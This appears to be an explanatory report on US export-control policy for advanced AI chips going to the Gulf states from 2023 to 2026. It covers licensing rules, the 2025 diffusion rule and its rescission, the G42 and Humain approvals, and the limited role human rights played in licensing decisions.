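# US policy on advanced AI chips for the Gulf states, 2023 to 2026

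## How the Gulf came under US chip controls, 2023 to 2024

Since 2023 the United States has required exporters to get a license before shipping the most capable artificial intelligence chips to the Arab Gulf states: Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Most of these chips come from one American company, Nvidia. The UAE and Saudi Arabia, the most eager buyers in the Gulf, have the money and energy for very large data centers. The US government said it required the license because chips sold in the Gulf might end up serving China. But US export law also lists protecting human rights among its purposes, which raises the question of whether the Gulf governments' own conduct, as well as their ties to China, ever affected who could buy.

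### Chips, licenses and country groups

An advanced AI chip performs enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, and training and running a large AI model consists almost entirely of these operations. Developers link thousands of chips in a data center so that they work as one machine. The same cluster can run a chatbot one day and search camera footage for faces the next.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the Export Administration Regulations, which govern exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. It also decides license applications, together with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. The regulations require a license to export certain types of items to certain destinations, which they define by country group, a list of states that share some trait. Group A:5 contains close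 partners, D:1 countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 those that raise missile concerns, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo, including China. If the item and destination match a license requirement, the exporter must apply, and officials assess the application under a license review policy. This may be a presumption of approval, under which they grant the license unless they find a reason not to; a presumption of denial, which the applicant must overcome; or case-by-case review, which has no default outcome. Two countries subject to the same license requirement can therefore have very different chances of approval.

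To decide which chips count as advanced, BIS uses total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform per second. The formula doubles this number because each step consists of two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is working on. Nvidia's H100, in its main data center version, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 494.5 MacTOPS, so its score is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. The chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the score is the same. Nvidia's brochures give speeds twice as high because they assume a shortcut that skips zeros, which BIS does not count. The H100's score is more than three times the threshold of 4,800 that BIS set in October 2023. The older A100, at 4,992, is just above it.

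### The 2023 curbs

Nvidia disclosed the first restriction in a quarterly filing dated August 28, 2023. During the quarter that ended on July 30, the government had told the company that it needed an additional license for some A100 and H100 products going to "certain customers and other regions, including some countries in the Middle East", as quoted in Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia’s sales of AI chips to some countries*. Nvidia did not name the countries or give a reason. Officials had explained an earlier requirement, a year before, by the risk that products would be used for, or diverted to, military purposes in China, according to Arab News' *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia to some Middle East countries*. The South China Morning Post found it unclear what danger exports to the Middle East posed. Nvidia expected no immediate material effect on its results.

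The 2022 US controls on advanced chips applied to China and Macau. In October 2023, a new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) extended the license requirement to every destination in country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6, the groups of favored partners. The rule took effect on November 17, 2023. It covered any data center chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. It also covered those with a TPP of 1,600 or more if they had enough performance per unit of area, because buyers could otherwise have matched a restricted chip by connecting several smaller ones.

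All six Gulf states fell under the requirement because they were on the missile list, Country Group D:4. The January 1, 2024 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) lists Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE in D:4 and in D:3, the group for chemical and biological concerns. It lists none of them in D:1, D:5, A:5 or A:6. (The UAE left D:3 and D:4 in July 2026, under a rule in the Federal Register (2026).) BIS used an existing list, made for other purposes, that happened to cover most of the Middle East, rather than drawing up a new list of states with AI ambitions or a record of smuggling. Israel was also in D:4 but was exempt from the requirement because it was in A:6.

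The US reviewed license applications for Gulf buyers with a presumption of approval. The exception depended on a buyer's ownership rather than its location, as the cases below show.

| Buyer of an H100 under the October 2023 rule | License needed? | Review policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf or American company, in a Gulf state | Yes | Presumed approval |
| Company with a Chinese parent, in a Gulf state | Yes | Presumed denial |
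| Any company in China | Yes | Presumed denial |
| Israeli company, in Israel | No | None |

Under a new license exception, exporters could still send data center chips in a lower performance band and consumer chips to the Gulf without getting a license or notifying BIS. They needed a written purchase order, and no military user could be involved.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified extending the controls to more countries almost entirely by reference to China. It cited credible reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China that held such chips. It wanted to stop diversion through third countries, especially those with commercial and research ties to China in AI. Diversion here includes remote access as well as smuggling, since a Chinese developer that rents time on a cluster in Abu Dhabi gets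 the computing power while the chips stay where they are. BIS asked cloud companies for comments on rules that would make them check who their customers were. The rule described the 2022 controls as aimed at China's "military modernization and surveillance efforts", but BIS's case for adding the new countries did not mention how their governments might treat their own people.

In November 2023, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was working with customers in the Middle East and China to obtain the required licenses, Fortune (2023) reported.

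### G42 and the fear of diversion

American officials worried about G42, an AI group in Abu Dhabi, more than any other company. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. G42 had worked with the Chinese genomics company BGI on Covid-19 testing, had used Huawei equipment, and had held a stake in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, through an investment fund. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House select committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List, the register of foreign organizations that need a license to receive US goods. Being listed would, in practice, have cut G42 off from Nvidia.

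G42 chose to work with the US rather than China. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both countries, and by February 2024 it reported that it had sold its Chinese investments. In April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. The companies backed the deal with a binding "assurance agreement" on security and responsible AI, which they had worked out in consultation with the US and Emirati governments.

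It is hard to establish whether those commitments limited surveillance or other abuse by the Emirati state, because the companies announced the agreement without publishing it. They presented it as a guarantee of safe, trusted and responsible AI, which could include a limit on surveillance or could mean little more than network security and the removal of Chinese equipment. All the known pressure on G42 concerned security and its ties to China. Members of Congress had objected to its Chinese partners, and the US government needed a promise about those partners to let the deal proceed.

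The deal did not give the region as a whole easy access to chips. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that US officials had slowed licensing of large AI chip shipments to the Middle East while they reviewed the national security implications of big data centers abroad. The presumption of approval still formally applied, but it did not require officials to decide quickly, and a delay can hurt a company planning a data center nearly as much as a refusal.

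### The data center program of October 2024

On October 2, 2024, BIS gave data centers a way to avoid the licensing queue by expanding its validated end user program. Under the program, the government vets a company once, and exporters can then ship to it without a license for each consignment. The program had previously covered only China and India. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), published in the Federal Register, opened a version to data centers in any country where advanced chips needed a license, except countries under arms embargo. All six Gulf states qualified as locations. BIS expected only about ten applications.

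To pass the vetting, an applicant had to list its current and potential customers, describe its physical and network security, disclose dealings with blacklisted organizations, and explain how much computing power each use would require. Its government had to assure Washington that the technology would be used safely and securely. Once approved, the data center had to admit American inspectors and report twice a year on its stock of chips, how it was using them and who its customers were. BIS could add conditions, such as a ban on providing computing power above a set threshold to countries of concern.

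The factors for approval did not include human rights. Officials were to weigh the applicant's record of compliance with US export controls, its relationships with US and foreign companies, its ability to prevent "misuse and diversion" of computing resources, and the host country's own export controls. "Misuse" might cover a police force tracking critics, but BIS gave no such example, and its sample conditions all dealt with security and unauthorized users. The preamble listed mass surveillance among the things adversaries could do with AI and gave China as the example. The program also excluded crime control items, such as police equipment, which the United States controls partly to prevent human-rights abuse. This exclusion kept those items from getting faster approval but did not restrict how data centers used their chips.

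### Where human rights stood in export law

The statute behind these rules is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its statement of policy lists the purposes for which the United States should use export controls, among them preserving US military superiority, strengthening the defense industrial base, and carrying out American foreign policy, "including the protection of human rights and the promotion of democracy". BIS therefore has authority to control a chip on human-rights grounds, though the passage does not require it to.

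BIS has used that authority most directly for crime control items, such as certain shotguns, fingerprint computers and police-model infrared viewers. Exporters need a license for these items expressly to promote respect for human rights abroad. Advanced AI chips are not on the list, and BIS controls them under the heading of regional stability. As of June 2026, the eCFR's *Regional stability* requires reviewers to consider the American interest in promoting human rights throughout the world for firearms and military items. Its paragraph on chips does not mention human rights and contains presumptions that vary by country and, since the diffusion rule of January 2025, by quantity.

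Human rights can also affect a chip license because of a rule change in October 2020. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had applied its human-rights test only to crime control items, and had asked whether there was evidence that the importing government might have violated internationally recognized rights. Its *Amendment to Licensing Policy for Items Controlled for Crime Control Reasons* (2020) changed the test to whether there was a risk that anyone, including a private company, would use the items to violate or abuse human rights. BIS also extended the test to items controlled for any other reason, except those it restricts because they are in short supply in the United States. It gave censorship, surveillance, detention and excessive force as examples of abuse.

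As written, that extension covers chips, because an H100 bound for Riyadh needs a license for a reason other than short supply and nothing in the wording exempts it. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained the change, it mentioned telecommunications, information security and sensors, not processors, but it offered those as examples. The provision is still in force, since it appears unchanged in the copy of the regulations that BIS kept online in April 2026. In principle, then, a Gulf application in 2024 had a presumption of approval that a human-rights test could defeat.

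It is less clear how far the human rights test covers AI chips. It applies only where the recipient could use the item "specifically to violate or abuse human rights", a phrase that suits a phone-tapping system better than a general-purpose processor. Read narrowly, the test would rarely apply to such chips, because they are not specifically suited to abuse. Officials could instead read it broadly and ask only whether a particular buyer could use a particular cluster for abuse, a question that a data center serving a Gulf security ministry would plainly raise. The broad reading fits BIS's stated purpose better, since BIS was deliberately moving beyond goods made for policing.

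There is no public sign that BIS ever applied the human-rights test to a Gulf chip application. This is weak evidence that it did not, because the law generally bars the agency from disclosing license applications, so a refusal or condition on human-rights grounds could have remained private. The 2020 provision covers the review of license applications, but a data center approved under the validated end user program no longer needs a license for each shipment. Human rights was not among the listed vetting factors for the program, so unless officials chose to raise it, a Gulf data center could have joined and received its chips without anyone applying the test.

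## The January 2025 diffusion rule and its place for the Gulf

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule, took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It extended the license requirement for advanced AI chips to exports to every country, then exempted the closest allies and set quotas for most other countries. Earlier controls had addressed the risk that China or another hostile state might get even a small number of chips. BIS now also wanted a say in where companies built clusters large enough to train the most advanced AI models, because it saw some risk of theft or diversion in every foreign country, including allies.

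The rule's quotas affected the Gulf states much more than its worldwide license requirement did, because these states already needed licenses. Since 2023, officials had reviewed Gulf applications of any size with a presumption of approval. The new rule kept that presumption only up to a fixed amount of computing power, beyond which officials would refuse applications.

### Three tiers

Lawyers described the result as three tiers. The top tier was 18 allies and partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies from these places could buy chips there without a license after certifying, among other things, that they would not pass the chips on to companies from outside the group. The bottom tier was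 Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, for which BIS kept its presumption of denial. All other countries, including the six Gulf states, were in the middle tier.

BIS said it chose the 18 because their governments had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies, and because their business environment would encourage firms to use advanced AI in ways that served security and foreign policy interests shared with the United States. The White House gave much the same explanation in a fact sheet, and neither it nor BIS mentioned democracy or human rights.

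All 18 are democracies, but being a democracy was not enough to qualify. Poland and Portugal, members of both NATO and the European Union, were in the middle tier with Saudi Arabia, and so was Israel, which until then had not needed a license. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's briefing for clients, attributes the middle-tier placements to Washington's belief that those governments had not yet adopted restrictions on chips and computing power like those of the United States and its closest allies. If that is right, the UAE could have improved its case by policing re-exports and Chinese customers, without changing how it treated its critics.

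### How many chips a Gulf buyer could get

BIS set the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), adding up the scores of all the chips a buyer received. Dividing by the H100's score of 15,824 gives the rounded chip counts that the White House published. A newer chip with twice the score would use up a quota twice as fast.

| Route | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s | What the limit covered |
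|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no license | 26.9 million a year | About 1,700 | Each buyer |
| Ordinary license | 790 million for 2025 to 2027 | About 50,000 | The whole country |
| Ordinary license, after a government arrangement | Up to 1.58 billion for 2025 to 2027 | About 100,000 | The whole country |
| National validated end user | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027 | About 40,000, rising to 320,000 | Each company in each country |

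Suppose a company in Abu Dhabi with no Chinese owner wanted to build a data center with 60,000 H100s, or about 949 million TPP.

Under the exemption for small orders, which allowed 1,700 chips a year, the company would need 35 years to fill the building. It could not get a larger allowance by buying through subsidiaries, because BIS counted all purchases under the same ultimate parent together. The exemption suited universities, hospitals and research organizations, and the White House expected the overwhelming majority of chip orders to fall under it. Buyers using it had to order directly from the exporter rather than through a distributor and certify that they were within the limit. Their chips did not count toward the national cap.

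Gulf buyers may not have been able to use this exemption at all. BIS described it as open to every country outside the bottom tier, and so did a government notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* (2025). But in the same rule, BIS revised the list of exemptions for advanced chips going to Country Group D:4, which then included the Gulf states, and left this one out. It was still missing from eCFR's *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions* in July 2026. This was probably a drafting mistake, since BIS wanted small quantities to be available almost everywhere. Still, a cautious exporter would have asked before shipping.

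For anything larger, the company could apply for an ordinary license. Officials would review applications with a presumption of approval until the UAE reached 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, and with a policy of denial after that. Chips exported before 2025 did not count. The Abu Dhabi company could therefore get about 49,900 of its 60,000 chips, and only if nobody else in the country got any under the cap. BIS gave every middle-tier country the same allowance, so Bahrain could have bought as much as Saudi Arabia. It also required a purchase order with each application, so a company could not reserve part of the cap for chips it had yet to order. As the law firm Covington read the rule, American and allied companies would get a presumption of approval even inside the UAE, regardless of the cap.

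The Emirati government could up to double the cap by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. Doubling it would make room for all 60,000 and leave about 40,000 for the rest of the country through 2027. The White House hoped that such arrangements would build an "ecosystem of shared values", but the subjects it listed for them were export controls, clean energy and technology security. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), still listed no countries with a higher cap in late July 2025.

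The company's best hope was to become a national validated end user, under an expanded version of the October 2024 vetting program for data centers. Each approved company got its own quota in each country, separate from the national cap. The quota was 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025 and rose to 949.5 million in the second, just enough for the 60,000 chips. By 2027 the company could have had 320,000 chips. Several companies could hold the status in the same country, so three Emirati operators could have had 960,000 in total. BIS set the schedule to keep each company about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it thought developers would need to train the most advanced models.

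In return, the company would have to remove Chinese advanced chips and networking equipment from its supply chain, report Chinese investors, and show that it could verify the chips had stayed in the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers. It could rent out computing power and run AI models for others, but it would need permission to train a closed model (one whose developer does not publish it) that required 10^26 or more operations, the threshold BIS used for the most advanced systems. The Emirati government might also have to reach an arrangement with Washington first. BIS was inconsistent on this point. In the application procedure, it wrote that officials "may" seek government assurances before approving a company, but in the guidelines it required an arrangement for eligibility.

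A foreign company could also build the data center and rent the capacity to the Emirati company, which would not own the chips. Cloud providers from the United States and the 18 allies could apply to become universal validated end users, which would let them build anywhere outside the bottom tier under a single approval. They could place up to 7 percent of their worldwide AI computing power in any one middle-tier country and up to 25 percent in all of them combined. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. To put 60,000 H100s in Abu Dhabi, a provider would need the equivalent of about 857,000 worldwide.

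### Human rights as a reason and as a test

BIS gave the risk to human rights as one of its reasons for controlling advanced AI. Citing a 2024 assessment by US intelligence, it warned that AI models could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks, and "assist in human rights violations, such as through mass surveillance". It also quoted President Biden's memorandum warning that misused AI could "bolster authoritarianism worldwide" and facilitate human-rights abuses. But BIS did not connect this risk with the Gulf. The surveillance programs it mentioned were China's, and the White House attributed such misuse to "countries of concern", a term that BIS used for the bottom tier.

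Respect for human rights also became a condition of approval for validated end users, which it had not been in October 2024. The guidelines for both kinds of validated end user, reproduced in full in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, require "a credible plan to or demonstrated track record of respecting human rights". The company must also ensure that nobody, including its customers, uses its chips to support activities that enable human-rights abuses or the repression of democracy, including censorship, "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance" and abusive collection of genetic data. It has to monitor its own compliance, report any failure and open its records to BIS, which can revoke its status or deny it more chips.

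The human-rights requirement applied to the data center's operator, not the state. An Abu Dhabi company could have met it while the Emirati government was imprisoning its critics, as long as the company's own plan or record satisfied the reviewers. That distinction is hard to maintain for G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. BIS included companies' parents and subsidiaries when it vetted for military ties, but did not write them into the human-rights requirement.

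The state could still have mattered as a customer. BIS could inform an operator that a particular military or intelligence agency might enable human-rights abuses, and the operator would then have had to make sure its chips did not support that agency. National validated end users also had to report their customers twice a year, so BIS could have noticed an Emirati security service among them.

BIS would have judged the plans itself, in consultation with other departments, and it set no standard of proof. It did not explain what would make a plan credible or how far back a record should go, and a company with a poor record could offer a plan instead. The security requirements were far more specific. BIS named the published standards that a data center had to meet, banned windows in the server areas, and required an accredited outside assessor to certify compliance with the main cybersecurity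 standard every year. It did not require outside certification that a company respected human rights.

Smaller buyers did not face this test. A Gulf security ministry buying 1,700 chips a year would have needed neither a license nor a human-rights plan if the small-order exemption applied. An applicant for an ordinary license would have faced only the general human-rights provision of 2020, and it is unclear whether that provision covers AI chips. BIS told officials to consider human rights in one kind of smaller sale, in which less powerful chips went to arms-embargoed countries or to companies from those countries. Officials were to check whether the buyer had military or intelligence ties that raised "national security or human rights concerns". That review could have covered a Chinese-owned firm in Dubai but not an Emirati one.

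### The argument over the caps

Chip and cloud computing companies had fought the rule before it appeared. Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle lobbied against it without success, according to Fortune (2025). Glueck (2024), an executive vice president of Oracle, predicted in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* that the United States would cede most of the world's advanced AI projects to China and might lose its lead in cloud computing. In January, Glueck (2025) called the proposal "highly complex and wildly overbroad" in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*. Glueck did not dispute the rule's aim, and in a third essay, *America Last* (2025), agreed with the "China hawks" that beating China in AI was the defining economic and security issue of the time and warned that China would put all the resources it could into taking the lead.

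NVIDIA objected on principle as well. It argued that the government had been wise, for decades, not to dictate how companies designed and sold mainstream computers. Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order* quotes the company's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, who wrote that the rule "threatens to derail innovation and economic growth worldwide". NVIDIA also had a lot of money at stake, since it earned more from chip sales abroad than at home.

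Fortune reported that governments also objected, though less over American market share than over their own standing. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) made the broadest version of this argument, saying that if AI is becoming the main source of economic and military power, rationing chips creates a two-tiered world in which a small group of countries dominates the rest. It also predicted that the policy would backfire.

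The administration replied that the rule would spread American technology rather than hold it back. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that it would help build "a trusted technology ecosystem around the world", and that officials had considered allies' desire to share in AI's benefits. BIS argued that the caps affected only very large clusters and that a three-year schedule gave companies predictability. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, offered a more practical defense. It argued that the United States cannot police every data center in the world, so the rule would limit the total supply of chips to leave less spare computing power that could reach China.

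Much of the dispute was over what a buyer would do on reaching the cap. Glueck expected China to gain the business. The Biden administration expected the buyer to accept American security terms in exchange for more chips, and it offered each vetted company a quota that would grow to more than six times the standard national cap. G42's decision to give up Chinese hardware is some evidence for the administration's view, but G42 did so before any cap limited what it could get in return.

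Neither prediction was really tested, because the caps never operated. BIS had given exporters until May 15, 2025, to comply, although it planned to count exports toward the caps from January 1 on its online dashboard (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). In late January, Gibson Dunn advised companies to prepare because it expected the Trump administration to keep much of the framework. Shortly before the deadline, the administration instead announced that it would rescind the rule.

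## The May 2025 reversal and the Gulf approvals

The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, that it was rescinding the diffusion rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. BIS planned to publish a regulation formalizing the rescission and, later, a replacement rule, but it gave no date for either.

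President Trump began a tour of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE the same day.

### What stayed in force

The rescission removed the caps but did not affect earlier chip controls, as the law firm Steptoe advised clients, so Gulf buyers still needed a license under the October 2023 rule. A Polish company could again buy chips without a license, as it could before 2025, while a company in Abu Dhabi had to apply for licenses one at a time, as it had in 2024.

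BIS also issued new guidance on May 13, warning exporters that they might need a license if they knew a data center would use American chips to train AI models for a Chinese company and the models could serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The guidance also listed eleven warning signs of diversion. A Commerce Department official told Axios that it was meant to stop adversaries from using workarounds to get American chips (*Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home*, 2025). Axios reported that the department would, in effect, have to approve whatever deals the president and the companies announced.

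Kessler's order also shelved the rule's human-rights requirement for validated end users. Large Gulf shipments went back to individual licensing, where the general human-rights provision of 2020 still applied, at least formally. BIS did not mention human rights in its reasons for dropping the rule or in its plans for a new one.

### The deals of the Gulf trip

Without quotas, each Gulf state had to negotiate the number of chips it could get. On May 15, in Abu Dhabi, President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the unveiling of a planned ten-square-mile AI campus. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus, which would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power, more than any other AI site outside the United States. American companies would operate the data centers, and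 only large American cloud companies and other approved providers could use the computing power.

The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The UAE's ambassador in Washington gave a target of 200 megawatts for 2026 (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*).

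The campus came under a new framework between the two governments, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. Under the exchange described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE would pay for American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own and bring its national security regulations closer to those of the United States, including strong protections against diversion. These commitments added to the UAE's pledge in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' four-paragraph summary, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), said the two governments would form a joint working group within 30 days. *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*, published by Middle East AI News, reported that the group held its first interagency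 meeting in March 2026.

Neither government announced how many chips the UAE would get. The reported figures came from unnamed people who knew of the talks, and the terms were still under negotiation. *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, Reuters) described a preliminary agreement for 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year through at least 2027, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies. A working group would decide later what counted as an advanced chip and what security the UAE had to provide. *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, Bloomberg, 2025) reported the same volumes and put G42's share over the life of the deal at the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s.

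The Saudi plans centered on Humain, an AI company owned by the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In a joint announcement with NVIDIA (2025), Humain said it would start with 18,000 GB300s, Nvidia's newest processors at the time, and install several hundred thousand chips over five years, with up to 500 megawatts of capacity. The US government had not yet approved these planned purchases. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025) lists Saudi data center investments in the United States and technology spending in both countries, but no chip volumes.

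### The wait for licenses

The first licenses took about four months. The administration had tied them to Emirati investment in the United States, which was to match the value of the chip shipments dollar for dollar, according to NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a Bloomberg report from October. A US official told Bloomberg that the first Nvidia licenses came only after the UAE had made concrete investment plans. The licenses went to American companies with facilities in the country, including Oracle, and G42 got none. The pace frustrated some Emirati officials.

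Microsoft was the first company to get licenses for the UAE under the Trump administration, in September. Microsoft (2025) disclosed that they covered GB300s equivalent to 60,400 A100s, in addition to the equivalent of 21,500 A100s it had accumulated there under Biden administration licenses. Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025), an Associated Press story, reported this as "more than 60,000 Nvidia chips", which greatly overstates the number of chips. If Microsoft converted by total processing performance (TPP), 60,400 A100s at 4,992 each come to about 302 million TPP. That equals about 19,000 H100s, or between 3,800 and 5,700 GB300s, using the conversion rate worked out below.

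On November 2, CBS broadcast an interview in which Trump said of the most advanced chips that "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States". Microsoft announced the licenses the next day, and they stood despite his statement.

It was still unclear whether Gulf companies could buy chips for themselves. A few weeks after the Gulf trip, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told lawmakers that allies could buy, "provided they're run by an approved American data center operator". On November 19, 2025, while Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman was visiting Washington, the Commerce Department authorized exports to G42 and Humain themselves. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, which does not mention an American operator.

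| Buyer | Publicly announced plans | Press reports from unnamed sources | Licensed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies in the UAE | Would operate the Abu Dhabi campus; no chip total | About 400,000 chips a year | Microsoft: equivalent of 60,400 A100s; Oracle and others: undisclosed |
| G42 | Would build the 5-gigawatt campus; no chip total | About 100,000 chips a year | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s |
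| Humain | 18,000 GB300s at first, several hundred thousand chips over five years | None comparable | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s |

On the day of the approvals, Humain expanded its plans and said it intended to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips for data centers in Saudi Arabia and the United States, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia*. Any chips sent to the American sites would not need an export license.

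Even licensed chips took time to arrive. Humain received at least some in December 2025, but only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42 by July 2026, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). The UAE Embassy says advanced American AI chips arrived in May 2026, six months after the approval.

### How one approval compares with the old caps

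To compare G42's 35,000 GB300s with the diffusion rule's three-year cap of 790 million TPP for the whole UAE, one needs to know how many H100s a GB300 is worth. The figures that Hawkins and colleagues reported give a rough exchange rate, since G42's share of 100,000 chips a year would come to 300,000 over three years:

1,000,000 to 1,500,000 H100s ÷ 300,000 chips = about 3.3 to 5 H100s per chip

35,000 GB300s × 3.3 to 5 = about 117,000 to 175,000 H100s

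117,000 to 175,000 H100s × 15,824 = about 1.85 billion to 2.77 billion TPP

The approval for a single company therefore covered 2.3 to 3.5 times the computing power allowed under the cap for the whole country, and exceeded even the doubled cap of 1.58 billion TPP.

The conversion between GB300s and H100s is approximate. Bloomberg's sources spoke of the most advanced chips on the market, which by 2027 could have included more powerful successors to the GB300, so the upper figure may be too high. The calculation also treats each GB300 as one processor, as Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) does. Nvidia also uses the name for a module with two of these processors, and if officials were counting modules, the totals would double. But the approval would exceed the 790 million cap even if a GB300 were equivalent to only one and a half H100s.

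The approval looks less generous when compared with the diffusion rule's other route, national validated end user status. With that status, G42 could have built up 5.064 billion TPP in the UAE by 2027, and the November approval came to 37 to 55 percent of that. To qualify, however, G42 would have had to meet the published security standards and the human-rights requirement. Bloomberg's sources put the larger deal discussed in May at about four times what G42 could have bought under the diffusion rule, which is consistent with a baseline of 320,000 H100s, the quota for a single vetted company. G42's share would have been 20 to 30 times the ordinary national cap.

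The 35,000 approved chips would fill about 7 percent of Stargate UAE, based on a January 2026 estimate by the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, that one gigawatt requires about 500,000 chips. Talal Al Kaissi, a G42 executive who negotiated with the Commerce Department, told Semafor that the campus would need "a lot more" (*Abu Dhabi's G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more*, 2025).

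### The conditions

The Commerce Department made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. It said BIS was "engaging with the companies" about the requirements, which suggests some details were still unsettled. The Middle East Institute, which favored the sales, called this a "vague mandate" and urged the department to publish the terms so that other buyers and investors would know what to expect.

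In its statement on the approval, G42 (2025) said that a US-approved compliance system called the Regulated Technology Environment would govern the chips. Al Otaiba had described the system in May as a set of physical and cybersecurity rules, with regular audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments. These measures could help catch someone removing chips from a building or a Chinese firm renting them under another name. Neither description includes a rule against using the chips to monitor or repress people in the UAE.

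### The argument over China and offshoring

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI who had led the talks with the UAE, argued that the country that built up its network of partners fastest would win the AI race. In October, he claimed that Trump's policy "boxes China out of the Middle East", whereas Biden's had pushed the region toward Beijing. Lutnick argued that the UAE agreement would extend American technology to an important partner. He said that American companies would run the data centers and that there would be strong guarantees against diversion.

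Seven congressional Democrats disputed the claim that China would supply the Gulf if the United States did not. In a joint statement from Senator Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Coons, Shaheen, Reed, Kelly, Himes, Krishnamoorthi on Trump’s Middle East AI* (2025), they argued that China made fewer chips in total than the Gulf deals offered, and that its chips were worse. Huawei's sales effort in the UAE supports their argument, at least for 2025. Bloomberg reported that the company was offering potential customers a few thousand chips of an older model, plus remote access to better systems in China, and had made little progress by July. Sacks and others saw this as a reason to sell faster, while some Trump officials saw it as evidence that Huawei had little to sell. A few thousand older chips could not have replaced 500,000 new ones a year, though Huawei's capacity might grow over the life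 of a large campus.

The critics also feared that the Gulf deals would help China. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, called for "verifiable guardrails" before any agreement went ahead, citing the committee's earlier warnings about G42. Some administration officials believed that the May accord's security terms were not detailed enough, according to Bloomberg. They also thought the United States had received too little in return when the planned volume rose from about 100,000 chips a year to as many as 500,000.

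Critics also worried that the United States would be moving a strategic industry abroad. The seven Democrats warned that the country could come to depend on the Middle East for AI as it had once depended on the region for oil. In response, the administration pointed to the UAE's promise to build matching capacity in the United States. That would bring in investment but would not increase the supply of chips, and critics were complaining partly that American developers were already short of them.

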